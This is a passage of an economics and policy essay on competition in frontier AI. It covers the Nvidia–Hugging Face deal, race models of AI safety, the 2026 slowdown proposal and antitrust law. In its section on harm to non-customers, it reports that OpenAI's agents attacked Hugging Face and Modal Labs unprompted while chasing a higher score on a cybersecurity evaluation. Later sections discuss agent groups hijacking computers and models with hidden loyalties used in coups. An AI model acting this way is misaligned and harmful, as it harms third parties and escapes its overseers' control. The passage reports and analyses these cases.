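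Buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia the main route by which many open-weight developers reach their users. Nvidia could then rank models that work best on its own chips more highly, or give makers of other chips worse tools. This is not a killer acquisition, because Hugging Face doesn't compete with Nvidia's chips. Nvidia is paying about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue of about $150 million. Investors in AI often pay for growth, but a price this high suggests that Nvidia may expect benefits elsewhere in its business.

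Nvidia has promised to keep the site open and let it continue working with other chip and cloud companies. It presents the deal as support for open alternatives to closed systems such as OpenAI's. Nvidia has a reason to keep the site popular, because people who download models need chips to run them. But it would gain more if those people could not easily choose another company's chips. Model files are easy to copy, so developers could move theirs to a new site, but they would have to persuade their users to follow.

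The Justice Department is asking whether acquiring Hugging Face would let Nvidia control a basic distribution point for AI and use it to hurt rivals. By 29 October it had not publicly challenged the deal or made a second request, a demand for more information that begins a longer review. The inquiry is part of a wider investigation of Nvidia. According to 鲍, in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, officials are also asking whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. The inquiry is not evidence that Nvidia did so.

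In Europe, regulators are studying Nvidia's promise to keep Hugging Face neutral, and ten civil society groups have asked them to investigate the deal. Bologa (2026) explains in *AI Antitrust* that the regulators may lack the power to review it, because EU rules normally require at least two of the companies to each have EU sales above €250 million. Hugging Face's worldwide sales are below that. In 2024 the European Commission reviewed Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, another small company, after Italy referred it. Nvidia challenged that review in court, and a ruling is due this month. Nvidia expects to complete the Hugging Face deal in the first half of 2027.

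### If investors stop paying

A financial crash could remove challengers even if the leaders didn't plan it. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a bust like the railway busts could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. A developer that spends $10 billion a year more than it earns depends on investors to survive. Google can pay for its research from advertising, so it could keep going and buy a failing competitor's staff, chips and customers cheaply.

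This would reverse Schumpeter's process, because the challengers would be the ones to fail, and they might fail because they ran out of money rather than because their products were worse. A merger could look harmless at the time if the challenger would otherwise close. A regulator would need to know whether anyone else would buy the failing company, perhaps for less money, and keep it running as a competitor.

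A crash would also help some newcomers by making chips and experienced researchers cheaper, and people could keep using the open-weight models they had already downloaded. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* suggests that research on these models could support later innovation, much as other abandoned investments have. It still predicts that the benefits will spread less widely than in earlier booms, whether the infrastructure's owners prosper or consolidate after a crash.

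### When protecting entrants reduces their reward

A rule that protects newcomers may also hurt them later, because a newcomer that becomes the leader will face the rule itself. Segal and Whinston analyse an industry where one firm leads at a time and a newcomer may replace it. The rule raises the newcomer's profit when it enters, but lowers its profit later, when another newcomer challenges it. Innovation increases if the early gain is worth more than the later loss.

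If the rule leaves the leader's profits alone in years when nobody enters, each dollar it takes from a leader facing a newcomer reduces the value of entering by

δφ / [1 − δ(1 − φ)],

where δ is the value today of a dollar received next year and φ is the yearly chance that someone replaces the leader. If δ is 0.9 and φ is 0.3, the result is 73 cents. A rule that gives a newcomer an extra $1 billion on arrival, and will later cost it $1.2 billion when it is challenged, is worth about $120 million to the newcomer and encourages innovation. If the later cost is $1.5 billion, the rule discourages it.

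A rule that also restricts leaders when nobody is entering is more likely to do harm. With the same numbers, each dollar the rule costs leaders in every year without entry reduces the value of entering by $1.70. Rapid growth also strengthens the leaders' case, and is the best argument against broad protection for entrants in AI, because a newcomer's first-year profits are then small compared with what it hopes to earn later. If the market is about to double, the rule's $1 billion benefit on arrival shrinks to $500 million while the later cost stays at $1.2 billion, so the rule now discourages innovation.

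However, the trade-off often disappears when a practice works by discouraging newcomers' research, as exclusive contracts do. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that an improved product, worth $10 more to each customer, will appear next year. Without a contract, the leader has a 60 per cent chance of keeping its $10 margin, so it expects to earn $6 from each customer. To get customers to commit for the year, it must give them a $4 discount to compensate for the better product they may miss, which also leaves it with $6.

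The contracts therefore benefit the leader only by making entry less likely. If 60 of 100 customers have signed, a newcomer can earn only $400 in its first year instead of $1,000, so it will spend less on research. Each customer signs because one signature makes no difference to the newcomer's decision, even though they would all be better off if nobody signed. Limiting such contracts helps newcomers and customers without reducing what a future leader can expect to earn for any given chance of being replaced. To justify offering businesses discounts for using only its models, a developer would need to show some other benefit, such as a commitment that lets it reserve computing capacity more cheaply.

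## Whether more rivals make frontier AI safer

Competition regulators care about exclusive contracts and acquisitions because these can leave customers with worse products or higher prices. Neither that concern nor Schumpeter's measure, the long-run growth of output, covers harm to people who never bought the products.

### Harm to people who are not customers

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Modal Labs on their own initiative. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Neither company had asked for the agents' work, so neither could have prevented the attack by choosing another developer. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders an externality.

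Airline passengers can die in a crash, so an airline with a bad safety record loses bookings. Competition therefore gives airlines a reason to be careful. It can also give AI developers a reason to fix faults that their customers notice, such as an agent that deletes a customer's files. It gives them much less reason to stop their agents from attacking third parties.

Suppose another month of testing would cost a developer $100 million and prevent an expected $500 million of harm to outsiders. The delay would also cost it $50 million in sales if no rival were ready, or $300 million if one were, bringing the total cost to $150 million or $400 million. If the developer expects to pay nothing for the harm, it will skip the test in both cases. If it expects to pay for 60 per cent of the harm, or $300 million, it will test only when no rival is ready. If it expects to pay for all the harm, it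 will test in both cases.

In this example, the threat of entry reduces safety only when the developer pays for some but not all of the harm. This is probably usual for very large harms, because a court cannot collect more than a company is worth. Also in this example, protecting a leader from rivals doesn't make it careful if somebody else pays for all of the harm.

Entry can also make AI less safe when customers want something dangerous. If one developer refuses to help someone break into other people's computers, that person can turn to a developer with weaker safeguards. Each new developer gives them another chance of finding one.

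### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) gives the best-known formal argument that competition makes AI dangerous. In its model, several teams race to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.

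The winner's level of safety equals the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. The other teams' precautions affect the outcome only by affecting who wins. A team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a safe win by a rival at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

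Suppose the leader's capability is 1.0, its rival's is 0.7, both teams know this, and *e* is 0.6. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, its score would be 0.2. The rival could then win with a safety level just under 0.5, for a payoff of almost 0.5. Its payoff if the leader won would be only 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the rival would undercut the leader. To stay ahead, the leader has to reduce its own safety level to 0.5, where the rival no longer gains by undercutting it. The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent.

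In general, if Δ is the leader's advantage in capability over the second team, the leader's level of safety is

*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

This formula does not include the number of teams, so an extra team matters only if it changes the gap between the first two. In the example, a newcomer with a capability of 0.6 changes nothing. One with a capability of 0.9 cuts the leader's advantage from 0.3 to 0.1 and raises the chance of disaster to 83 per cent. One with a capability of 1.6 becomes the new leader, with an advantage of 0.6, which is large enough for it to take every precaution.

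### When an extra team raises the danger

On average, extra teams narrow the gap between the leading teams. The table below gives the chance of disaster when each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. A larger μ means skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

| Number of teams | All capabilities public, μ = 1, *e* = 1 | All capabilities public, μ = 4, *e* = 1 | Each team knows only its own, μ = 1, *e* = 0.1 |
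|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 23% | 39% |
| 3 | 75% | 32% | 38% |
| 5 | 83% | 45% | 40% |
| 10 | 91% | 65% | 52% |

In the first two columns, every extra team increases the danger. In the third, going from two teams to three slightly reduces it. Each team in that column chooses a safety level of *c*/[1 + *e*(*n* − 1)], where *c* is its own capability, *e* is the enmity between teams and *n* is the number of teams. With a third team, the winner is likely to be more capable, and more capable teams choose more safety. When enmity is low, this effect at first outweighs the extra pressure to cut safety.

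Armstrong and his co-authors also found that information tends to make the race more dangerous. With two teams, μ at 4 and *e* at 1, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows either team's capability, 8 per cent if each knows only its own, and 23 per cent if each knows both. When OpenAI and Anthropic published their pretraining losses in November 2026, they gave each other some indication of how close the race was. Sharing such information could be harmful in a race, but developers would need it to check that everyone was keeping an agreement to slow down.

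### What the race model leaves out

In the model, teams race once, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Real developers release a series of AI systems and can become more careful after a serious failure. The model leaves this out, which makes it too pessimistic. It is also too optimistic about having many teams, because a developer that comes second can cause a disaster too.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warn that describing AI development as a race can encourage governments and companies to cut corners. In the model's terms, such talk may raise *e*. A regulator who uses the model to justify trying to beat a rival country would worsen the problem the model describes.

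Others dispute that a developer has to lose the lead to be safe. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the company was founded partly to make developers compete on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes how this works in hiring. When people join because of a responsible practice at Anthropic, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

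Amodei has an obvious interest in this account and offers no figures, but the account is plausible for practices that researchers or customers can see. He also accepts that commercial pressure to cut corners is very real, and that a leading company speeds up the whole field even while setting a good example.

### Rivalry in the developers' own documents

Developers' safety policies show that they expect competition to affect their precautions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

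Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar clause in 2025, under which the company might lower its required safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. The reason was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. In February 2026, Anthropic went further and dropped its commitment to pause development even if rivals did not. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

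The 2025 clauses only gave permission, which a developer may never use. The February 2026 change is stronger evidence, because Anthropic gave up an existing commitment, citing what rivals might do. That reason may be sincere and even correct, but it is the same reasoning as in the race model, where each team's caution depends on how close the next team is.

Rivalry has also spread precautions. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this a "great idea" and said his company would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Giving evaluators this access costs a developer far less than a long pause in training. The record so far suggests that developers will match each other's cheap precautions but make expensive ones conditional on what their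 rivals do.

OpenAI is a partial exception, because it paused its own training after the Hugging Face attack. Axios reports Altman as saying that the incident had forced the company to pause. The intense public attention gave OpenAI reasons to stop that it would not normally have.

### Why fewer developers might be safer

Suppose each developer has a 5 per cent chance each year of releasing something disastrous. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 14 per cent with three developers and 40 per cent with ten. A government with few qualified inspectors can also watch three companies more closely than ten.

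Agreements are also easier to make when there are few developers. In the earlier example, the leader and its rival would both gain by agreeing to take every precaution. The leader would still win, and the value of the outcome would rise from 0.5 to 1 for the leader and from 0.2 to 0.4 for the rival. But the rival could then break the agreement, win with a safety level just under 0.7, and get nearly 0.7, so each side must be able to check what the other is doing. Two developers need one arrangement for checking each other, while ten need 45 if every developer checks every other.

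The best safety argument for tolerating a few leading developers is that they could agree to slow down together. Schumpeter instead thought a few firms could be acceptable because others might replace them. For the safety argument, the threat of entry is part of the problem, because a newcomer might not join the agreement.

The argument for keeping the frontier small is weaker if dangerous abilities spread anyway. Open-weight models have tended to match the leaders' performance within about a year, so limiting the number of leading developers may only delay when many companies have the same abilities. The delay is useful if developers and governments use it to build defences. Having few developers also does not guarantee that they will agree, and two evenly matched developers that distrust each other can run a more dangerous race than ten with one far ahead.

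### Shared faults and influence over the rules

If many customers rely on the same model, its faults reach all of them at once. Suppose a hospital uses one AI system to check another, and each misses 5 per cent of dangerous errors. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 0.25 per cent. But if both systems are built on the same model, they may miss nearly the same errors, and the second check would then add little.

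More developers do not always bring more variety, however. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made mistakes that were more alike, even when the models came from different companies. A newcomer that distils a leader's model would probably inherit many of that model's faults. Different methods are therefore worth having for safety as well as for innovation.

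A few large companies may also find it easier to influence their regulators. Suppose a weaker rule would be worth $1 billion to an industry. Four equal companies would each gain $250 million, enough to justify a large lobbying campaign, while a hundred would each gain $10 million and might leave the lobbying to others. Regulators may also depend on the leading developers for technical advice, since few other people know how the newest models work.

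Supervision of a few companies can therefore fail in a way that affects the whole industry. If a regulator accepts the leaders' view that some risk is negligible, there may be no independent developer able to show that they are wrong. This is a reason to have outside evaluators and public research as well as rivals, since rivals have reasons to exaggerate a leader's faults.

### Concentration of political power

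Korinek and Vipra warn that concentration in AI could lead to an unprecedented accumulation of power as the technology advances. A company that sold most of the world's cognitive work would have far more influence than one that dominated search or cars. Governments might depend on it for defence and administration, and would then find it harder to restrain the company or break it up. Low prices would not reduce this danger, and might increase it by encouraging everyone to use the same supplier.

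*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize control of a state. In the past, anyone attempting this needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they could refuse. AI systems that could replace these people would remove that check. The paper identifies three main dangers: AI systems openly loyal to an institution's leader, hidden loyalties built into a model, and exclusive access to abilities that would help in a coup, such as planning and cyberattacks.

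Rivals help most against the risk that one group has exclusive access to the most capable models. If several developers have similar models, one group cannot easily gain a decisive advantage, and others can use their own systems to detect or resist an attempt. This protection would weaken if a developer's lead reinforced itself, because the second-best model might be too far behind to help. More rivals would also not provide the inspection of training needed to address hidden loyalties in models.

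Having several developers also offers little protection against a head of government who can command them all. Each additional company with a powerful model adds people who might misuse it or let somebody steal it. Spreading this power is safer only if the groups that hold it can check each other.

### Agreeing on the facts and still disagreeing

Someone who fears accidents most and someone who fears a seizure of power can agree on every probability and still want different numbers of developers. The following figures are invented:

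| | Three developers | Ten developers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a catastrophic accident | 4% | 8% |
| Chance that a small group seizes power | 5% | 2% |
| Total harm if both outcomes are equally bad | 9 | 10 |
| Total harm if a seizure of power is twice as bad | 14 | 12 |

Three developers are better than ten if a permanent dictatorship and the accident are equally bad, but ten are better if the dictatorship is twice as bad. Measuring market shares or catching-up times could not settle a disagreement about how bad each outcome is.

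People also disagree about what would happen to the few developers under each policy. Supporters of a small frontier tend to expect the companies to cooperate under close supervision, while opponents tend to expect them to race each other and write their own rules. These are predictions about how institutions will behave, so evidence can help assess them. Both were tested in autumn 2026, when the leading developers asked for permission to cooperate.

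### The call to slow down

The idea had support inside the companies well before September. In June, Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, pointed out that antitrust law might prevent one. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao.

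Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down in his first essay, published on 12 September. AI had begun to speed up its own development drastically, and the Hugging Face attack had shown a group of agents pursuing a goal in ways nobody had asked for. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

Amodei did not ask developers to stop training models. He wanted them to take enough time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm it. He thought that even an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

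1. Outside evaluators work inside each frontier developer, check that it keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei said parts of this would need government support because of legal obstacles.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

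Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the other leaders responded quickly. Within about an hour, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) wrote "Dario is right." At 12:30, Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind, said the essay pointed towards the right path, though the details needed work.

These statements show that the heads of four competing developers could agree on a direction in nine hours, but not that their companies had agreed on how much to slow down. Berkowitz noted that they still had to settle what "slow" and oversight would mean.

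### The request for antitrust relief

The second step of the plan raised a legal problem. Developers compete mainly by improving their models, so an agreement to improve them more slowly limits the kind of competition Schumpeter valued most. American courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

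Good intentions are a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The court held that a defendant cannot justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. An AI developer would face a similar difficulty if it defended an agreement to slow down by arguing that competition makes AI unsafe.

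Amodei therefore asked for a narrow waiver that would let competitors hold safety conversations, which governments would only have to permit (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Constantin adds that the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, so developers could not ask for an equivalent permission in Europe.

Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption before addressing safety. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September, four consumers used these statements in a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google.

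*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the consumers allege the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The consumers want an injunction and damages of three times their losses. In their complaint, they rely on public statements and press reports, and describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. They do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are false.

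The lawsuit shows why a developer might want legal protection before joining safety talks, but it does not prove that the companies broke the law. Several executives can say publicly that they favour slowing down without promising each other anything. What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind discussed during those weeks would be better evidence than their endorsements of an essay.

Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had sought to add a narrow antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill earlier in the year, before the essay appeared. Congress had enacted no exemption by 18 September, according to the consumers' complaint.

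Republicans strongly opposed the request. *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’* (Mark, 2026) reproduces a Politico report of a hearing on 15 September. Senator Ted Cruz called it "lunacy" for AI executives to warn of destroying the world while trying to lock in a monopoly. Senator Josh Hawley said he would never consent to letting three or four of the most powerful companies in history collude.

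Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, also doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are compatible if a developer believes that regulation will come too late. But Ferguson had reason to be wary, since an incumbent could use either regulation or an exemption to limit competition.

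Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption, but Amodei had asked for a narrow one. The scope matters because developers allowed to exchange safety test results would still compete over their products, whereas allowing them to agree on release dates would directly restrict that competition.

### Would a slowdown entrench the leaders?

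Critics had accused Amodei of using fear against his competitors even before he called for a slowdown, as in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*. In August, David Sacks, a former Trump official, said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. After the September essay, Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, people would know the call for a slowdown was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

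In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he argued that Anthropic was winning the race, was preparing to go public, and should not have so much power over the rules. In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Allyn (2026) reported that critics warned a slowdown could consolidate the leaders' power just as many other companies were trying to catch up.

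Whether a slowdown would entrench the leaders depends on which developers it restricts. Suppose the leader scores 60 on some measure, a follower scores 50, and both gain 20 points a year. The follower is then six months behind.

| Kind of slowdown | What happens to the follower |
|---|---|
| Only the leader slows, to 10 points a year | It catches up in a year |
| Both slow to 10 points a year | It stays 10 points behind, which is now a delay of a year |
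| Both stop at 65 | It draws level after nine months |

The critics are right about the second design, because a speed limit that applies to everyone increases the time by which the leader is ahead. The first and third designs help the follower. If American newcomers had to obey the same limit as the leaders but Chinese developers ignored it, the slowdown would protect the leaders from the newcomers and expose them to the Chinese developers.

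Amodei acknowledged the danger from China, writing that developers in democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their lead over developers in authoritarian ones. A nine-month lead would give them up to nine months for safety work before an unrestrained rival caught up. Anything that narrows the lead, including cheap entry, leaves less time for caution. The same reasoning applies inside the US if a newcomer stays outside the agreement.

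A slower race could also make entry more attractive, because a newcomer's advantage might last longer. In the earlier entry calculation, a newcomer whose advantage lasted one year had to earn $20 billion in that year to break even. If the advantage lasted two years, $10 billion a year would be enough. A newcomer might still stay away if it expected the leaders' agreement to keep it permanently behind.

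Safety rules can be a barrier to entry even without an agreement on speed. Tests and audits that cost $10 million a year would take 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, and 10 per cent at one with $100 million. Chen (2026), in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*, raises this concern about an accord the leading companies signed on 29 September that includes internal controls and independent audits. Chen also reports that 26 state attorneys general asked Congress to legislate on AI safety without shielding the leaders from competition. Rules that apply only above a certain level of capability would spare most small companies, but not a newcomer trying to reach the frontier.

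The companies may also never cooperate closely enough to form a cartel. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, argues that technology executives are too competitive, and that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wants no part in one. That should reduce the fear of a lasting cartel, but it also makes a voluntary slowdown less reliable, since a single well-funded developer outside it could make the others speed up again.

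### Other ways to coordinate

Some proposals would protect safety work without exempting agreements to slow AI development from antitrust law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes fears inside the companies that working together would attract antitrust scrutiny, and quotes Anthropic's request for official guidance on which kinds of safety coordination are legal. An article in Lawfare suggests that the Justice Department and the FTC could say they will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. It also proposes safe harbours, which would give legal protection to defined kinds of cooperation.

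Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the debate about an antitrust waiver suggests. Under existing American law, for example, companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned collaboration. They can also register a joint research venture, which limits the damages they would owe if they later lost in court. These routes suit shared research and testing much better than a limit on how fast each company may improve its products.

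Critics of the exemption also offered alternatives. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for it a "ruse" but accepted that safety talks could take place under a different structure.

The main options would affect rivals differently:

| Option | What it could do for safety | Risk to competition |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing test results and reports of incidents | Helps every developer find dangers sooner | Low, if they leave out prices and release plans |
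| Common safety standards | Stops a developer from winning by skipping basic precautions | Leaders may write standards that suit their own methods |
| Outside evaluators in each company | Lets rivals trust that others are keeping their commitments | Low, if evaluators do not pass on trade secrets |
| A private agreement on pace | Gives every member more time | High, because members stop competing to improve |
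| A public limit on pace | Can also bind companies that would not join an agreement | Depends on who sets the limit and how it treats newcomers |

In his November essay, Amodei put more emphasis on limits set by government. He proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and regulate the pace of frontier development. He also said that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. With a law in place, competitors would have much less need to negotiate a limit among themselves, and the law could bind newcomers as soon as they reached the frontier. But the leaders would have a strong reason to influence where legislators set the limit, and the law would not bind developers in other countries.

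## The legal test for relying on future entry

In antitrust reviews, merging companies often argue that a newcomer will replace the competition their merger would remove. American and European regulators accept this argument only if entry would be timely, likely and sufficient.

### The American test

The American wording comes from the 2023 merger guidelines, under which the Justice Department and the FTC consider whether entry induced by the merger would be "timely, likely, and sufficient in its magnitude, character, and scope" to prevent or counteract the harm. The guidelines date from the Biden administration, but Vedder's *FTC and DOJ affirm commitment to Biden era merger guidelines* reports that Ferguson rejected calls to replace them because he wanted stability between administrations. Brown's *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* (2026) reports that the FTC was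 using them to assess AI mergers in January.

Earlier versions of the test were easier to satisfy. The 1992 guidelines generally counted entry as timely if it would have a significant effect within two years of initial planning. The 2023 guidelines give no number of years, but require entry to replace the lost competition before any harm occurs. They also require an entrant to at least match the scale, strength and durability of one of the merging companies, whereas under the 2010 guidelines several smaller entrants could be enough.

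The influential decision in *United States v. Baker Hughes* (1990) is closer to Schumpeter's view than the guidelines are. A federal appeals court allowed two makers of underground drilling rigs to merge. The government wanted the companies to show that entry would be quick and effective, but the court thought this demanded too much, because where barriers are low, "the threat of entry can stimulate competition in a concentrated market" even if nobody enters. The condition of low barriers would be hard to meet in frontier AI, given the cost of a training run.

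### The European equivalent

On 7 December 2026 the European Commission adopted new merger guidelines for mergers notified after 1 January 2027. EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026) describes them as taking a more dynamic approach, with more attention to innovation and investment. The 2004 guidelines they replace already required entry to be likely, timely and sufficient.

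The European Commission's April draft of the new guidelines, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE sulle concentrazioni fra imprese* (2026), keeps these three criteria and explains what evidence would meet them. If a merger combines two existing competitors, the Commission typically wants evidence that a rival has concrete plans to enter or expand at the relevant scale. Entry normally has to happen within two years. The Commission may look further ahead when entry is very likely, substantial and already affecting competition, for example because the newcomer has started building.

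The draft cites the merger of Viasat and Inmarsat, two satellite companies that supply internet connections to airliners. The Commission cleared it in 2023, partly because newer satellite operators such as SpaceX's Starlink were entering that business. Starlink already had satellites in orbit and airline customers, so the Commission was relying on much more than the possibility of entry.

The draft also addresses Schumpeter's claim about the threat of entry. According to the draft, a perceived threat may put some pressure on the merged company, but it is unlikely to make up for the loss of competition between two existing rivals unless entry is likely to occur at a relevant scale. The threat can more often be enough when the merger removes only a potential competitor. For example, if a leader buys a start-up that has not yet released a model, several similar start-ups might replace the threat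 it posed.

### Applying the test to two frontier developers

Suppose developer A has 35 per cent of business spending on models, B has 25, C has 20, and several others share the rest. B and C want to merge, which would raise the HHI by 1,000 points and lead the American agencies to presume the merger illegal. B and C reply that a start-up, E, will take C's place.

E expects to need nine months to get chips, six to train and test a model, and nine to win business customers. The total of two years is just within the Commission's usual limit. The American agencies might still find this too slow, because the merged company could cancel C's next model on the day the deal closes. E also has to aim to match the best models of two years from now, because a model that only matched today's best would be outdated when it reached the market.

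Whether E is likely to enter depends on the profit it expects after entering. Suppose entry would cost E $10 billion it could not recover, and E would earn only $8 billion at today's prices, so it has stayed out. After the merger, prices rise to a level at which E would earn $12 billion. But if E expects its entry to bring prices back down to today's level, it will still stay out. The American guidelines therefore direct the agencies to examine why the merger would attract a newcomer that had no plans to enter before. A good reason would be that large customers, unhappy about the merger, had signed long contracts with E, or that many of C's researchers had left to join E.

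If E had decided to enter regardless of the merger, the regulator should include E in both futures it compares. Customers could choose among A, B, C and E without the merger, but only among A, E and the merged company after it. E's entry would limit the merged company's power, but it would not replace C as a competitor.

To be sufficient, E's entry would have to replace what C contributed. If C sold cheap access to ordinary models, a company that hosts open-weight models might replace it. If C released a better model every few months and forced A to respond, E would need its own research programme, and distilling A's models would not be enough. E would also need enough capacity to serve customers. Moonshot soon had to turn away subscribers to Kimi K3, so a regulator could have accepted that its entry was timely and likely but not that it was sufficient.

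| Criterion | Evidence that would help B and C | Evidence that would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Timely | Delivery dates for chips, a training schedule, records of how long earlier entrants took | A public statement that E hopes to reach the frontier |
| Likely | A budget its board has approved, committed investors, profit forecasts at the prices expected after entry | The leaders' current profits |
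| Sufficient | Enough capacity for C's customers, contracts E has won against B or C, test results on long tasks | A high score on one benchmark, or many small developers |

An existing developer with its own chips and a capable model, such as Meta, would pass this test more easily by expanding than a start-up would by entering. Timeliness is probably the easiest of the three criteria to show in AI, because several companies have reached the frontier quickly. Sufficiency is harder to show, because few of them have won many business customers.

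### Microsoft and threats that had not matured

Courts have considered future competition in monopoly cases as well as mergers. In the late 1990s, Microsoft's Windows ran on more than 95 per cent of personal computers with Intel-compatible processors. Most software worked only on Windows, so customers had little reason to buy another operating system. Netscape's Navigator browser and Sun's Java technology threatened this position because programmers might one day write software for them that would run on any computer. Microsoft restricted how computer makers could promote Navigator, made deals with internet providers to favour its own browser, and misled Java developers about whether their programs would work outside Windows.

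In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), the appeals court discussed the idea that companies in such markets compete for temporary dominance. Katz and Shelanski cite this passage as one reason Schumpeterian competition became a prominent topic in antitrust. Microsoft argued that in a fast-changing market the government should have to prove monopoly power directly rather than infer it from market share and barriers to entry. The court rejected this argument and noted that Microsoft had not asked for a different standard for judging its conduct.

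Navigator and Java already had many users, but their growth into a substitute for Windows was only a prediction. The court left them out of the market when it calculated Microsoft's share because they could not yet replace an operating system. It still protected them, without requiring the government to prove that either would have succeeded. The government had to show only that they were reasonable threats when Microsoft acted and that excluding such threats could help preserve a monopoly. Otherwise, the court reasoned, a monopolist could "squash nascent, albeit unproven, competitors at will".

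This reasoning uses the dynamic argument to support enforcement. If the main check on a monopolist is a rival that is not yet established, the law has to protect that rival before anyone knows whether it will succeed. The court upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly, but overturned an order to split the company in two. The government then settled for restrictions on Microsoft's conduct, which expired in 2011. The decision is still a leading precedent on monopolies.

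### Google and the arrival of chatbots

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, chiefly through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. Google paid more than $26 billion for these placements in 2021. Mehta did not think AI had replaced search engines.

When Mehta chose a remedy in September 2025, hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots, and an Apple executive had testified that searches in its Safari browser had fallen for the first time. Mehta found that chatbots were performing some of the same functions as search engines but had not replaced them. He thought the AI companies were better placed to challenge Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, except perhaps Microsoft. But he could only predict whether they would restore competition, and he wrote that looking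 into a crystal ball was "not exactly a judge's forte".

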